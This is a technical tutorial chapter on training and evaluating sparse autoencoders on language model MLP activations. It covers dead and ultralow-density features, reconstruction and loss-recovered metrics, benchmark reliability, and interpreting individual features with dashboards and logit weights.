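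The worst cases were protein and vision models. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead features on every language model they tried, and γ for GPT-2 was below 1. But they studied the residual stream, so it's worth computing γ for MLP activations before training. As a rough guide, a layer that applied ReLU to normally distributed inputs centred on zero would have γ of about 0.7.

Centring doesn't help when the activations vary in only a few directions, because features pointing elsewhere are rarely among the k largest. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports the most dead features in Llama 3.1 8B at the sites with the lowest effective rank, a measure of how many directions carry the variance. These sites were the attention outputs in all layers and the MLP outputs in the last two. As a remedy, the paper tests initialising the features within the high-variance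 directions.

### Resampling

*Resampling* gives dead features new weights during training. Bricken and colleagues aimed each one at vectors that the SAE reconstructed badly:

1. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find the features that have not fired in the past 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on 819,200 randomly chosen vectors.
3. Give each vector a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
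4. For each dead feature, draw a vector with these probabilities, scale it to length 1 and use it as the new decoder direction.
5. Point the encoder row in the same direction, with 0.2 times the average length of live features' encoder rows, and set the encoder bias to zero.
6. Reset Adam's running averages for all the weights and biases that changed.

Squaring the loss concentrates the new features on the vectors with the highest loss. Among three vectors with losses of 1, 2 and 10, the third has a 95% chance of selection, compared with 77% without squaring. The short encoder row makes the new feature fire only weakly, which limits the disruption to features that already work. Without the last step, Adam would apply the old feature's running averages to the new one.

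This procedure worked better than doing nothing or drawing new random weights. But it still caused sudden jumps in the loss, and resampling too often made training diverge. All four rounds of resampling happened in the first tenth of the run, so features that died later stayed dead.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) uses the reconstruction error of a randomly chosen vector as the new direction, instead of the vector itself, so the new feature starts with what the SAE is missing. More frequent resampling can also work with TopK SAEs. Borobia and colleagues resampled theirs every 2,000 steps in runs of 20,000, and most of the 80 SAEs ended up using nearly all their features.

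### The auxiliary loss

Gao and colleagues replaced these sudden resets with an extra loss term that gives dead features a gradient at every step. The main features produce the reconstruction x̂ and leave an error e = x − x̂. The program then takes the dead features with the largest encoder values, up to a number k_aux, and uses them to produce a reconstruction ê of the error. The full loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + α ‖e − ê‖²

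with α usually 1/32. Suppose the error is (0, 2) and a dead feature has direction (0.6, 0.8) and encoder value 1. The auxiliary loss is 0.6² + 1.2² = 1.8, and it would be zero if the direction were (0, 1) and the value 2. Training therefore turns the feature towards the missing part of the vector and strengthens its response. Once its encoder value ranks among the k largest on some token, it is alive again. Until then, it has no effect on the main reconstruction.

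Gao and colleagues set k_aux to a power of two near half the length of the residual stream. The same rule gives 1,024 or 2,048 for GPT-2 small's MLP activations. The auxiliary loss adds about 10% to the compute used in training. In some of their tests without countermeasures, up to 90% of features died. With the auxiliary loss and encoder rows copied from the decoder, only 7% were dead in an SAE with 16 million features.

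Later tests also found that the auxiliary loss had a large effect. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), 54% to 69% of features were dead in SAEs with a standard encoder trained on Gemma 2 2B without this loss. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports that in SAEs with 9,216 features trained on text embeddings, the average number of dead features fell from 2,713 to 38 at k = 64, and from 1,296 to 184 at k = 128.

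The auxiliary loss can't help some dead features if the program applies ReLU to their encoder values, as many do. A feature whose value is always negative then contributes nothing to ê and gets no gradient. Simon and colleagues found that the auxiliary loss mostly prevented further deaths and did not revive features that had been negative from the start. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) replaces the ReLU in this term with a leaky version, which lets a small part of negative values through, and confirms on artificial data that the gradient returns. A good starting b_d avoids much of the problem.

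### The ultralow-density cluster

Some features still fire but are useless. Bricken and colleagues plotted histograms of feature density on a logarithmic scale and often saw two peaks. In one run, the peaks were near one activation per 100,000 tokens and one per 10 million. Almost all the features in the denser group were interpretable, but almost none were in the other group, the *ultralow-density cluster*. Counting dead features misses this cluster, and resampling doesn't replace its features, because a feature that fires once in 10 million tokens still fires about ten times in 102 million.

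Nanda found a larger cluster in a one-layer GELU model with 2,048 neurons. The SAE had 16,384 features, and training it on the MLP activations of 2 billion tokens took about 12 hours on one GPU. None of its features were completely dead, but about 60% fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. In Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary, 4% were dead and 7% were in the cluster. Nanda suggests that the difference may come from resampling with random weights instead of badly reconstructed vectors.

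Nearly all the rare features had nearly the same encoder direction, with 97.5% of their encoder rows having a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average. Random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. On one input, 95% of the rare features fired together. Their decoder directions had little in common, and removing the whole group lowered the percentage of loss recovered only from 92% to 91%.

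A second SAE with a different random seed learned almost the same shared direction, with a similarity of 0.96. This suggested that the direction reflected something in the language model, but Nanda could not find a meaning for it. Training a new SAE with encoder rows perpendicular to the direction produced another cluster with its own shared direction.

Templeton, Batson and Henighan (2024), in *Circuits Updates*, offer an explanation. They found that the rare features put almost all their encoder weight on neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. Because the encoder subtracts b_d, these neurons supply a nearly constant input. If a neuron is almost always near zero and its entry in b_d is 0.1, the encoder receives about −0.1 from it. An encoder weight of 5 on that neuron then lowers the feature's value by about 0.5 on almost every token, just as a lower encoder bias would.

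In their account, when a feature that has not found a useful direction fires, the L1 penalty pushes its activation down. Its weights on informative neurons shrink towards zero, while its weights on the weakly active neurons grow and act as an extra negative bias. The same b_d applies to every feature, so the failed features end up with the same encoder direction. That direction would then reflect the language model's average activity rather than a concept, which would explain why it recurs across seeds and has no obvious meaning. The account would also fit the failed repair, since other combinations of the same neurons can act as a negative bias.

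The cluster isn't inevitable, since Gao and colleagues saw only one peak in the densities of their TopK SAEs. But removing the L1 penalty does not rule out nearly dead features. On artificial data, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found features in BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs that fired too rarely to count as alive, despite an auxiliary loss, and these were most common at low L0. A density histogram over at least 10 million tokens is therefore a better check than the number of dead features alone.

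### Features that are almost always active

Some features have the opposite problem and fire on a large share of tokens. A large mean or a high L0 can cause this. Gao and colleagues found many dense features in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream from about k = 256, and especially at k = 512. At that point, an SAE can do well by learning the few hundred directions along which activations vary most, much as principal component analysis does. An early Anthropic test of the tanh penalty also produced many features that were active on over 10% of tokens and hard to interpret.

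A few dense features may be legitimate. Several of Gao and colleagues' SAEs contained one feature that was active on about 40% of tokens and fired more strongly later in the text, and another that was active on about 35% and fired more strongly earlier. A pair of dense features with nearly opposite decoder directions is less reassuring. Gao and colleagues suspect that one merely cancels the other's false activations.

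### Symptoms and fixes

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Loss jumps right after resampling | New features interfere with existing ones | Shorten the new encoder rows; resample less often |
| Loss spikes at other times, or becomes NaN | Learning rate too high; outliers or overflow in the activations | Lower the rate; cap the length of the gradient, often at 1; inspect the batch |
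| L0 drifts during training | λ is still rising; features are dying; the scale of the activations has changed | Wait until λ is constant; check dead features and average vector length; use BatchTopK or a target L0 |
| Most features are dead from the start | Large activation mean; variance in only a few directions | Start b_d at the geometric median; start features in high-variance directions |
| Most features die later | λ or learning rate too high; repetitive batches | Lower λ or raise it gradually; lower the rate; shuffle better; add the auxiliary loss |
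| Few dead features, but many that almost never fire | Sparsity pressure too strong | Lower λ or raise k; resample from badly reconstructed vectors |
| Features active almost everywhere | Large activation mean; L0 too high | Centre the activations; lower k or raise λ; check for features that track position |
| Decoder lengths drift away from 1 | The code never resets them | Rescale the directions after every step |

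## Checking how well the autoencoder reproduces the layer

A low training loss doesn't show how much of the MLP layer's function the reconstruction preserves. Researchers usually start with four measures on a held-out test set. L0 and the fraction of variance unexplained require only the activation vectors. To calculate loss recovered and KL divergence, researchers also have to run the language model with the SAE's output in place of the real activations.

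### Sparsity and variance

Any reconstruction score needs an L0 (the average number of active features per token) beside it, because using more features makes reconstruction easier.

The *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU) compares the SAE's error with the error of always predicting the average activation vector, x̄:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the SAE does no better than always outputting the average vector. Explained variance is 1 − FVU.

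Some programs instead divide by the average of ‖x‖², as in the earlier quick test for downloaded SAEs. This ratio can reveal a wrong hook, but an SAE can lower it just by reproducing the mean. In a layer that applies ReLU to normally distributed inputs centred on zero, the mean accounts for about 32% of the average squared length. An SAE that always returned the mean would therefore have a ratio of about 0.68, which looks like partial success, even though its FVU would be 1.

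For MLP activations, it's worth computing the FVU again after multiplying x, x̂ and x̄ by the down-projection W_down. The FVU on the raw activations includes errors in the null space of W_down, which have no effect on the rest of the model. If the FVU is 0.20 before the down-projection and 0.35 after it, the SAE reproduces the MLP's output to the rest of the model less accurately than it reproduces the activations themselves.

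### Reading a density histogram

An SAE's feature densities add up to its L0, so a histogram of the densities shows how activity is spread over the dictionary. With 24,576 features and an L0 of 100, the average density is about 0.4%. Most features are usually below this average, because a few dense ones contribute much of the total. For example, 80 features that are each active on a quarter of tokens contribute 20 of the 100.

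Dead features have a density of zero, which the histogram's logarithmic axis can't show, so they need a separate count. The sample size limits how low a density the histogram can measure reliably. With 10 million tokens, estimates much below one in a million are mostly noise.

Bricken and colleagues used these histograms to check how many features lay outside the ultralow-density cluster and how rare the rarest of them were. Wider dictionaries kept adding rarer features, which suggested that even their one-layer model had features they had not yet found. In wide dictionaries with a strong sparsity penalty, the useful features often overlapped with the ultralow-density cluster. They could separate the two groups by plotting each feature's density together with its encoder bias and the dot product of its encoder row and decoder direction.

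### Loss recovered

A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define loss recovered as

(L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_intact)

L_intact is the loss of the unchanged model, L_SAE is the loss with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activations, and L_zero is the loss with the activations set to zero. This code measures all three for layer 6 of GPT-2 small, along with the loss when every activation vector is replaced by the average one:

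```python
name = "blocks.6.mlp.hook_post"

def loss_with(replace):
    def hook_fn(x, hook):
        new = replace(x)
        new[:, 0] = x[:, 0]
        return new
    return model.run_with_hooks(
        tokens, return_type="loss", fwd_hooks=[(name, hook_fn)])

with torch.no_grad():
    L_intact = model(tokens, return_type="loss")
    L_sae = loss_with(sae)
    L_zero = loss_with(torch.zeros_like)
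    L_mean = loss_with(lambda x: mean_x.expand_as(x).clone())
```

Here `sae` returns the reconstruction and `mean_x` is the average activation vector. The fourth line of the function leaves the first position unchanged, since its activations are often outliers.

Suppose that the loss is 3.50 for the intact model, 4.50 with the MLP layer zeroed and 3.71 with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the layer's activations. Zeroing the layer raises the loss by 1.00 and using the SAE raises it by 0.21, so the loss recovered is (1.00 − 0.21)/1.00 = 79%. With the SAE, the geometric mean of the probability the model gives the correct next token falls from 3.0% to 2.4%.

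Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary, with 4,096 features, also recovered 79%. Their most extreme example, with 131,072 features and a weak L1 penalty (λ = 0.004), recovered 94.5%.

### Why the percentage looks better than it is

Bricken and colleagues think their percentages are overestimates, because a zeroed MLP may be "an especially bad baseline". Later parts of a model never receive a zero vector from this layer in normal use, so some of the damage comes from the unfamiliar input rather than from lost information. They also report that a newly trained transformer with a small MLP could reach similarly high percentages.

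Replacing the activations with their average, known as *mean ablation*, removes the information that varies between tokens but keeps the typical level. If mean ablation gave a loss of 4.00 in the example above, the same SAE would recover only 58%. The problem is worse in the residual stream, where zeroing the vector wipes out everything the model has computed so far:

| Baseline | Baseline loss | Loss with SAE | Recovered |
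|---|---|---|---|
| MLP activations replaced with their mean | 4.00 | 3.71 | 58% |
| MLP activations zeroed | 4.50 | 3.71 | 79% |
| Residual stream zeroed | 10.50 | 3.71 | 97% |

The SAE raises the loss by 0.21 in every row. Percentages from different sites are therefore not comparable, and a report that gives only the percentage leaves out the increase in loss, which is the most useful number.

An average over tokens also hides rare failures. Suppose the dictionary lacks a feature for a concept that occurs on one token in 100,000, and the model's loss rises by 2 on each of those tokens. The average loss rises by 0.00002, or 0.002% of the increase caused by removing the layer. A thousand such missing features would reduce the loss recovered by only 2 percentage points. Bricken and colleagues expect a long tail of rare features, with each further point of loss recovered requiring more features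 than the last.

The loss also depends only on the probability of the correct token. Suppose the intact model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the SAE changes them to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token is correct, the loss stays the same although the prediction has changed a good deal. *KL divergence* measures the change over all possible next tokens:

KL = Σ p ln(p/q)

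where p is a token's probability in the intact model and q is its probability after the substitution. In this case KL is 0.3 ln 4, or about 0.42. It can't be negative, so improvements on some tokens can't cancel damage on others. If the intact model's probabilities matched the true frequencies of next tokens, the average KL would equal the average rise in loss. A much larger KL means that the SAE is changing predictions in ways that the loss misses.

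KL also needs a baseline, such as mean ablation. If the average KL is 0.27 with the SAE and 0.60 with mean ablation, the SAE's KL is 55% lower than the baseline.

### What the reconstruction error contains

The size of a reconstruction error is a poor guide to its effect on the model, so one test is to compare it with a random error of the same size. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed an earlier, puzzling finding that, in the residual stream of GPT-2 small, substituting the SAE's reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than substituting a random vector at the same distance from the original activation. SAEs seemed to be dropping the very information the model needed.

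The random vectors were also a weak baseline. They spread their length evenly over all directions, including many along which real activations hardly vary. Lee and Heimersheim tried a more realistic error, the difference between two real activation vectors from elsewhere in the text, rescaled to the length of the SAE's error. Over about 2 million tokens, the average KL was generally close to the SAE's, although the match varied considerably between layers. SAE errors thus seem to be roughly as harmful as ordinary variation of the same size. This makes them less alarming, but they still should not be ignored.

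Noise spread equally across all directions would be an even weaker baseline for the MLP activations of GPT-2 small, because most of it would fall in the null space of W_down and not affect the layer's output.

The error is also partly predictable from the activation vector. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a linear map from the activation vector x to the error x − x̂ on 150,000 vectors and tested it on another 97,000. Across SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. A similar linear fit explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

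An SAE's error can be a linear function of its input x for different reasons. If the SAE shrank every input to 0.9x, its error would be 0.1x. If it missed one direction v of length 1 and got everything else right, its error would be (v · x)v. Engels and colleagues found that shrinkage alone could not account for the linear part of the error, and think this part includes features the SAE has not yet learned.

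The remaining, nonlinear part of the error may be harder to reduce. In the middle layers studied, its size stayed roughly constant as SAEs grew wider at a fixed L0, so the extra features reduced only the linear part. New SAEs trained on each part separately had an FVU of 0.59 for the nonlinear part and 0.54 for the linear one, and the features from the nonlinear part were somewhat less interpretable. Both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part still matters to the model. A slower encoder that searched for the best features on each token reduced the total FVU by 3% to 5%, but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

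### Fine-tuning on the model's predictions

Training the SAE *end-to-end*, on the language model's predictions, can make the remaining error less harmful. The end-to-end SAE that *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses for comparison minimizes KL divergence instead of reconstruction error. This takes a lot of compute because every training step has to run the language model with the SAE in place and send gradients back through the model's later layers.

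Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, gets most of the benefit from a short final stage. The SAE first trains normally on reconstruction error. For the last 25 million tokens, the loss becomes

½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α KL)

For each batch, α multiplies the KL divergence and equals the squared error divided by that divergence, so the two terms contribute equally to the loss. The total stays on the scale of the original loss, so existing sparsity penalties keep their relative weight. The learning rate starts at 0.00005 and falls to zero.

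In Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, this stage removed 20% to 50% of the rise in loss. The same reduction would shrink the rise of 0.21 in the earlier example to between 0.105 and 0.168, and increase loss recovered from 79% to between 83% and 90%. The results matched or beat full end-to-end training at most sparsity levels, but not at the sparsest setting, which had 20 active features per token.

Adapting the language model's weights around a fixed SAE also reduces the rise in loss. Combining this with fine-tuning the SAE added little, so Karvonen suggests that both methods correct the same easily fixed error. Fine-tuning the SAE is better for interpretability because it leaves the model under study unchanged.

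Fine-tuning improved predictions but did not reliably improve features. For ReLU SAEs, it raised scores on some tests of feature quality and lowered them on others. It also makes a feature's downstream effects less useful as independent evidence about its meaning, because the SAE has been trained on those effects.

### Tests with known answers

None of these measures shows whether the features are the right ones. With artificial data, researchers choose the directions themselves, so they can check the learned features against them. *SynthSAEBench* builds activation vectors from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some directions are correlated, and others form hierarchies in which a specific concept can be active only if a general one is. SAEs with 4,096 features train on 200 million of these vectors.

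To score the dictionary, the benchmark pairs features one to one with true directions and averages the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs, which gives the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC). To score the encoder, the benchmark uses F1 to measure how well each feature's firing matches the presence of its best-matching concept. F1 combines the share of the feature's firings that are correct with the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature fires.

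Better reconstruction did not always mean better feature recovery. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 scores but explained relatively little variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick features one at a time and subtract each before choosing the next, reconstructed the data well by exploiting chance overlaps between directions, without learning the true features. No design recovered all the true features, even though the data fitted the assumptions of SAEs perfectly. Real activations may not fit them. Bhalla and colleagues also found that when concepts follow curves or surfaces, an SAE can have low error without describing them coherently.

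In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) evaluated SAEs on GPT-2 small, using a task that researchers already understood. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attributes describe each prompt: the repeated name, the other name and the order in which they first appear. They used labels for these attributes to construct a *supervised dictionary*, whose features correspond to the attributes by design. They then compared SAEs with this dictionary on activations from the attention heads that perform the task.

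They measured performance by how much more likely the model considers "Mary" than "John", on a logarithmic scale. Their first test, *sufficiency*, replaces the activations with their reconstructions, as in the measurement of loss recovered. The second, *necessity*, keeps only what the dictionary missed:

x̄ + (x − x̂)

If the reconstruction contains everything relevant, removing it and leaving only the error should hurt the model as much as mean ablation. Suppose the score is 3.0 in the intact model and 0 after mean ablation. A score of 0.6 with only the error left would mean that the autoencoder had missed information that accounts for a fifth of the model's score. The same test works on MLP activations for any task with a measurable score.

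A third test measures how many features someone has to change to make the model behave as if an attribute were different. The SAEs contained interpretable features for the task, but they gave less control than the supervised dictionary. SAEs trained on the task's own prompts required fewer changes than SAEs trained on general text. Makelov and colleagues also found that an SAE could largely leave out one attribute when another had a slightly larger effect on the activations. This omission adds little reconstruction error, so it is easy to miss without labels.

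### SAEBench and its reliability

SAEBench extends such tests to many concepts and over 200 SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues trained seven designs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features on the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, and scored them on eight measures:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Does the model still predict well with the reconstruction? |
| Automated interpretability | Can a language model describe a feature well enough to predict where it fires? |
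| Sparse probing | Can one or a few features classify text by a known property? |
| RAVEL | Can changing features move Paris to Japan but leave its language as French? |
| Absorption | Does a feature for a word's first letter fail on some words while other features fill in? |
| Unlearning | Can suppressing features remove knowledge of biology but keep other knowledge? |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Can removing features stop a classifier of professions from relying on gender? |
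| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Does removing the features for one class harm only that class's classifier? |

Loss recovered did not reliably predict the other scores. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK SAEs had the best loss recovered, while Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of seven on it but first on five of the eight measures. Widening the SAEs generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability, but made absorption worse for nearly every design. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, somewhat below the L0 of about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found best for sparse probing.

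Some of these scores are unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the suite's tests of feature quality, including a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. He scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. Single scores from two SAEs have to differ by about 3.9 times the standard deviation of those five scores before the difference is convincing. That threshold was 0.004 on a score of 0.763 for the newer sparse probing with one feature, but 0.083 on a score of 0.094 for TPP with 50 features removed.

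Chanin then found that SCR and TPP scores with 500 features removed got worse as the SAEs trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better. On artificial data, a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained ones on SCR with its standard setting of ten features, and TPP with ten features did not correlate with MCC. Sparse probing correlated much better with MCC, with rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.87 when it used 16 features for concepts the SAE had room to learn. He recommends dropping SCR and TPP.

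This removes some of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs, but not the results on sparse probing and artificial data. The audit did not cover the absorption test.

Reconstruction error was the steadiest measure in the audit and separated SAEs most clearly. But it can be lower for the wrong SAE, because when L0 is too low, mixed features can reconstruct the activations with less error than the correct ones. Reconstruction measures are therefore best for finding bugs and for comparing training runs of one design at the same L0. Choosing between designs also calls for the newer sparse probing and a test on the concepts or task of interest. Even these tests may not show which SAE is better when the differences are slight. When Chanin compared four similar Matryoshka SAEs, the rankings from different measures were almost independent of each other, and several measures ranked a different SAE first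 for each training seed.

Another reason to run your own tests on the MLP activations of GPT-2 small is that SAEBench's main results come from the residual stream of a much larger model. Several patterns did not hold in Pythia-160M, which is close to GPT-2 small in size. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that small models represent concepts such as professions and spelling too weakly for these tests to work well.

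## Working out what a feature responds to

Reconstruction scores describe a whole dictionary, but not what any one feature means. To interpret a single feature, a researcher reads texts on which it is active, forms a hypothesis and tries to break it:

1. Collect examples from the feature's whole activation range, from barely active to its maximum.
2. Write a hypothesis precise enough for someone else to apply to new text.
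3. Measure how often the concept is present when the feature is active, and how often the feature is active when the concept is present.
4. Check whether the tokens that the feature makes more likely fit the hypothesis.

### Feature dashboards

A *feature dashboard* is a page that collects the material for these steps. It usually has a histogram of the feature's activations, example texts grouped by activation strength, and the output tokens that the feature promotes most and least. Bricken and colleagues built theirs from 100 million tokens, sampling only 10 from each context, and showed each sampled token with four tokens on either side. If a feature depends on earlier text, a window this narrow can hide what activates it.

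How the activation range is divided affects which examples are sampled. Bricken and colleagues divided the range between zero and the maximum into equal intervals and sampled from each. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, sampled from deciles, which each hold a tenth of the activations. Suppose a feature has 900 activations between 0 and 1, and 100 between 1 and 10. Taking the same number of examples from each of ten equal intervals draws nine tenths of them from the strongest 100 activations, while doing the same with deciles draws nine tenths from the weakest 900. Equal intervals therefore better show the activations that affect the model most, while deciles better show what the feature usually does.

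The length of the text chunks also affects which features fire. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% never fired in 10 million tokens of web text cut into 256-token chunks. With chunks of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, only 5% never fired, so some features needed longer contexts to fire.

### The Arabic-script feature

The best-documented example is a feature in the one-layer model's main dictionary that fires on text in Arabic script, including Farsi and Urdu. Bricken and colleagues chose it partly because a program can recognise the script from its Unicode characters, which makes this interpretation of the feature easy to test on millions of tokens.

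Their detector scores a string s by how much more likely it is in Arabic-script text than in the data as a whole. By Bayes' rule,

ln [P(s | Arabic) / P(s)] = ln [P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic)]

About 0.13% of the training tokens are Arabic script. For a string of only Arabic characters, P(Arabic | s) is 1, so the score is ln(1/0.0013), or about 6.6. For a string with any other character, the detector sets that probability to 10⁻¹⁰, and the score is about −16. Some tokens hold only part of a character, so the researchers estimated P(Arabic | s) for these from a sample of places where they occur.

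*Specificity* here means the share of a feature's active tokens on which the concept is present, which statisticians call precision. Arabic script made up 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired, about 620 times its share of the data. Specificity rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where its activation was above 5.

Most of the weak activations are therefore on other text, but each matters less than a strong one. In a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation, so it makes sense to weight each token by activation. Suppose 100 tokens have an activation of 0.2, of which 25 are Arabic, and another 100 have an activation of 6, of which 98 are Arabic. Arabic accounts for 62% of the tokens but 96% of the total activation. Bricken and colleagues also raise the possibility that a feature's direction is at a slight angle to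 the ideal one, which would make the feature respond weakly to other things.

*Sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature fires. It follows from the specificity, the feature density and the frequency of the concept:

sensitivity = specificity × density / frequency

If the feature were active on 0.12% of tokens, its sensitivity would be 0.81 × 0.12/0.13, or about 75%. Bricken and colleagues instead report a correlation of 0.74 between the feature's activation and the detector's yes-or-no output over about 41 million tokens. This correlation reflects both false positives and false negatives.

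Some of the Arabic tokens on which the feature does not fire follow a pattern. In five sampled texts, it did not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but a different Arabic feature did. Where the tokenizer splits a character into two tokens, the feature fires only on the second, and another feature fires on the first. A label such as "Arabic script" therefore correctly describes what activates the feature but is too broad to predict where it fires.

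A low correlation can also come from a flaw in the detector. A feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, had a correlation of only 0.38 with its detector. The researchers attribute this mostly to the detector, which also accepts hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature. A DNA detector rejected sequences with spaces, although the DNA feature correctly fired on them. Reading a sample of disagreements is the only way to tell whether the feature or the detector is wrong.

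### Features without a simple detector

Most concepts are harder to detect than a script. It would be hard to write a program that recognises text about fantasy games, for example. One of the 2023 researchers therefore rated a broader sample of SAE features and single neurons without knowing which were which. The 14-point scale covered confidence in the interpretation, how well it fitted the active tokens and the output tokens the feature made more likely, and how specific it was. The median score across the SAE features' activation intervals was 12, and intervals of stronger activation fitted the interpretations better than weaker ones.

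Language models can help measure sensitivity in these cases. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activated a feature, asked for 10 similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. This method doesn't use a written explanation of the feature, so a bad explanation can't cause a low score.

One study tested 2,061 features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on automated interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Human raters who saw texts that failed to activate such features judged 79% of them indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for texts that did activate the features. So the failures came mostly from the features rather than the generated texts.

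The sample favours simple features. Tian and colleagues left out features that fired too rarely or that often stopped firing when an example was cut down to 10 tokens on each side. These filters removed about four fifths of the features in the million-feature SAEs. Average sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

The texts that activate a feature most, which many dashboards show first, may not cover everything the feature responds to. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning in their top examples, with other meanings visible only at lower activations.

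Paulo and colleagues gave a language model the examples that most strongly activated one SAE feature, and it explained the feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Examples from the whole range of activations also included "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character, which suggests that the feature responds partly to spelling. The explanation based on the whole range was 93% accurate at distinguishing texts that activated the feature from those that didn't, compared with 74% for the one based on the top examples.

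Examples from the whole activation range can also produce a poor explanation. For a feature about food and leftovers, they led to a vague explanation about prepositions and articles, which scored 54%, little better than chance. The explanation from the top examples scored 89%. Sampling the whole range worked better on average, but it's worth writing one explanation from each set and testing both.

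Labels based on top examples can also describe the formatting of the labelling prompt. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, labelled 36,864 features from an SAE on the MLPs of SmolLM2, using the 16 contexts that activated each feature most strongly. Their prompt marked the active token with double angle brackets that were not in the text the model had read, and several of the labels describe text "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup".

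### Logit weights

The examples describe a feature's inputs. For its outputs, the simplest tool is a calculation from the model's weights.

As described earlier, an active feature adds f_i W_down d_i to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model normalises the final residual vector. It subtracts the mean of the coordinates (a linear map, π), divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. A diagonal matrix L approximates the last two operations. Finally, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the vector into a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token. Putting these steps together gives

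w_i = W_U L π W_down d_i

The entries of w_i are the feature's *logit weights*, one per token in the vocabulary, and f_i w_i estimates what the feature adds to the logits. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the model's probabilities, so Bricken and colleagues shift the weights to give them a median of zero.

Suppose a feature writes (0.6, 0, 0.3) to a three-dimensional residual stream. Subtracting the mean of 0.3 leaves (0.3, −0.3, 0). If L changes nothing and each coordinate corresponds to one token, these are the logit weights. An activation of 5 then adds 1.5 to the first token's logit and nothing to the third's, so the odds of the first token relative to the third are multiplied by e^1.5, or about 4.5.

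For layer 6 of GPT-2 small, the calculation takes a few lines in the older TransformerLens interface. By default the library folds the learned scale of the final normalisation into `W_U`, so the code has no separate L.

```python
v = d_i @ model.W_out[6]
v = v - v.mean()
w = v @ model.W_U
w = w - w.median()
top_tokens = w.topk(10).indices
```

In a one-layer model, only the final normalisation and the unembedding follow the MLP layer, so the estimate is nearly exact. The main error comes from treating the standard deviation as constant. If it is 2 at one position and 3 at another, the same activation has 1.5 times as much effect at the first, but the order of the favoured tokens is the same.

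In a deep model, a feature's logit weights measure only its direct effect on the output. A feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small also feeds 11 later layers, which can amplify its contribution, cancel it or use it to compute something else. Its logit weights may look like noise even if the feature is important, and a readable list of tokens may have little to do with its main effect.

Most of the Arabic-script feature's logit weights form a peak around zero, but there is a second, much smaller peak far to the right. The tokens in the second peak are mainly Arabic characters and the first halves of Arabic characters split across two tokens. These tokens match the feature's inputs, which is independent evidence of the kind described earlier. But logit weights can overstate a feature's effect, because they may be too small to matter once multiplied by typical activations, or because the feature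 may fire only where other features make the same tokens very unlikely. Ablation and clamping experiments, described later, confirmed this feature's effect.

Bricken and colleagues also automated this comparison. They gave Claude a feature's explanation, written from other evidence, and a list of tokens, half favoured and half random. Claude judged which tokens could plausibly follow when the feature fired, and was right 74% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

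### Reading features from weights alone

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) extend this approach to the input side. They multiply a feature's encoder weights by the model's token embeddings to find which input tokens push the feature to fire. They also calculate how the feature's decoder direction changes the queries and keys of the next attention layer. A feature can affect attention without promoting any recognisable token, so it may be useful even if its logit weights are unreadable.

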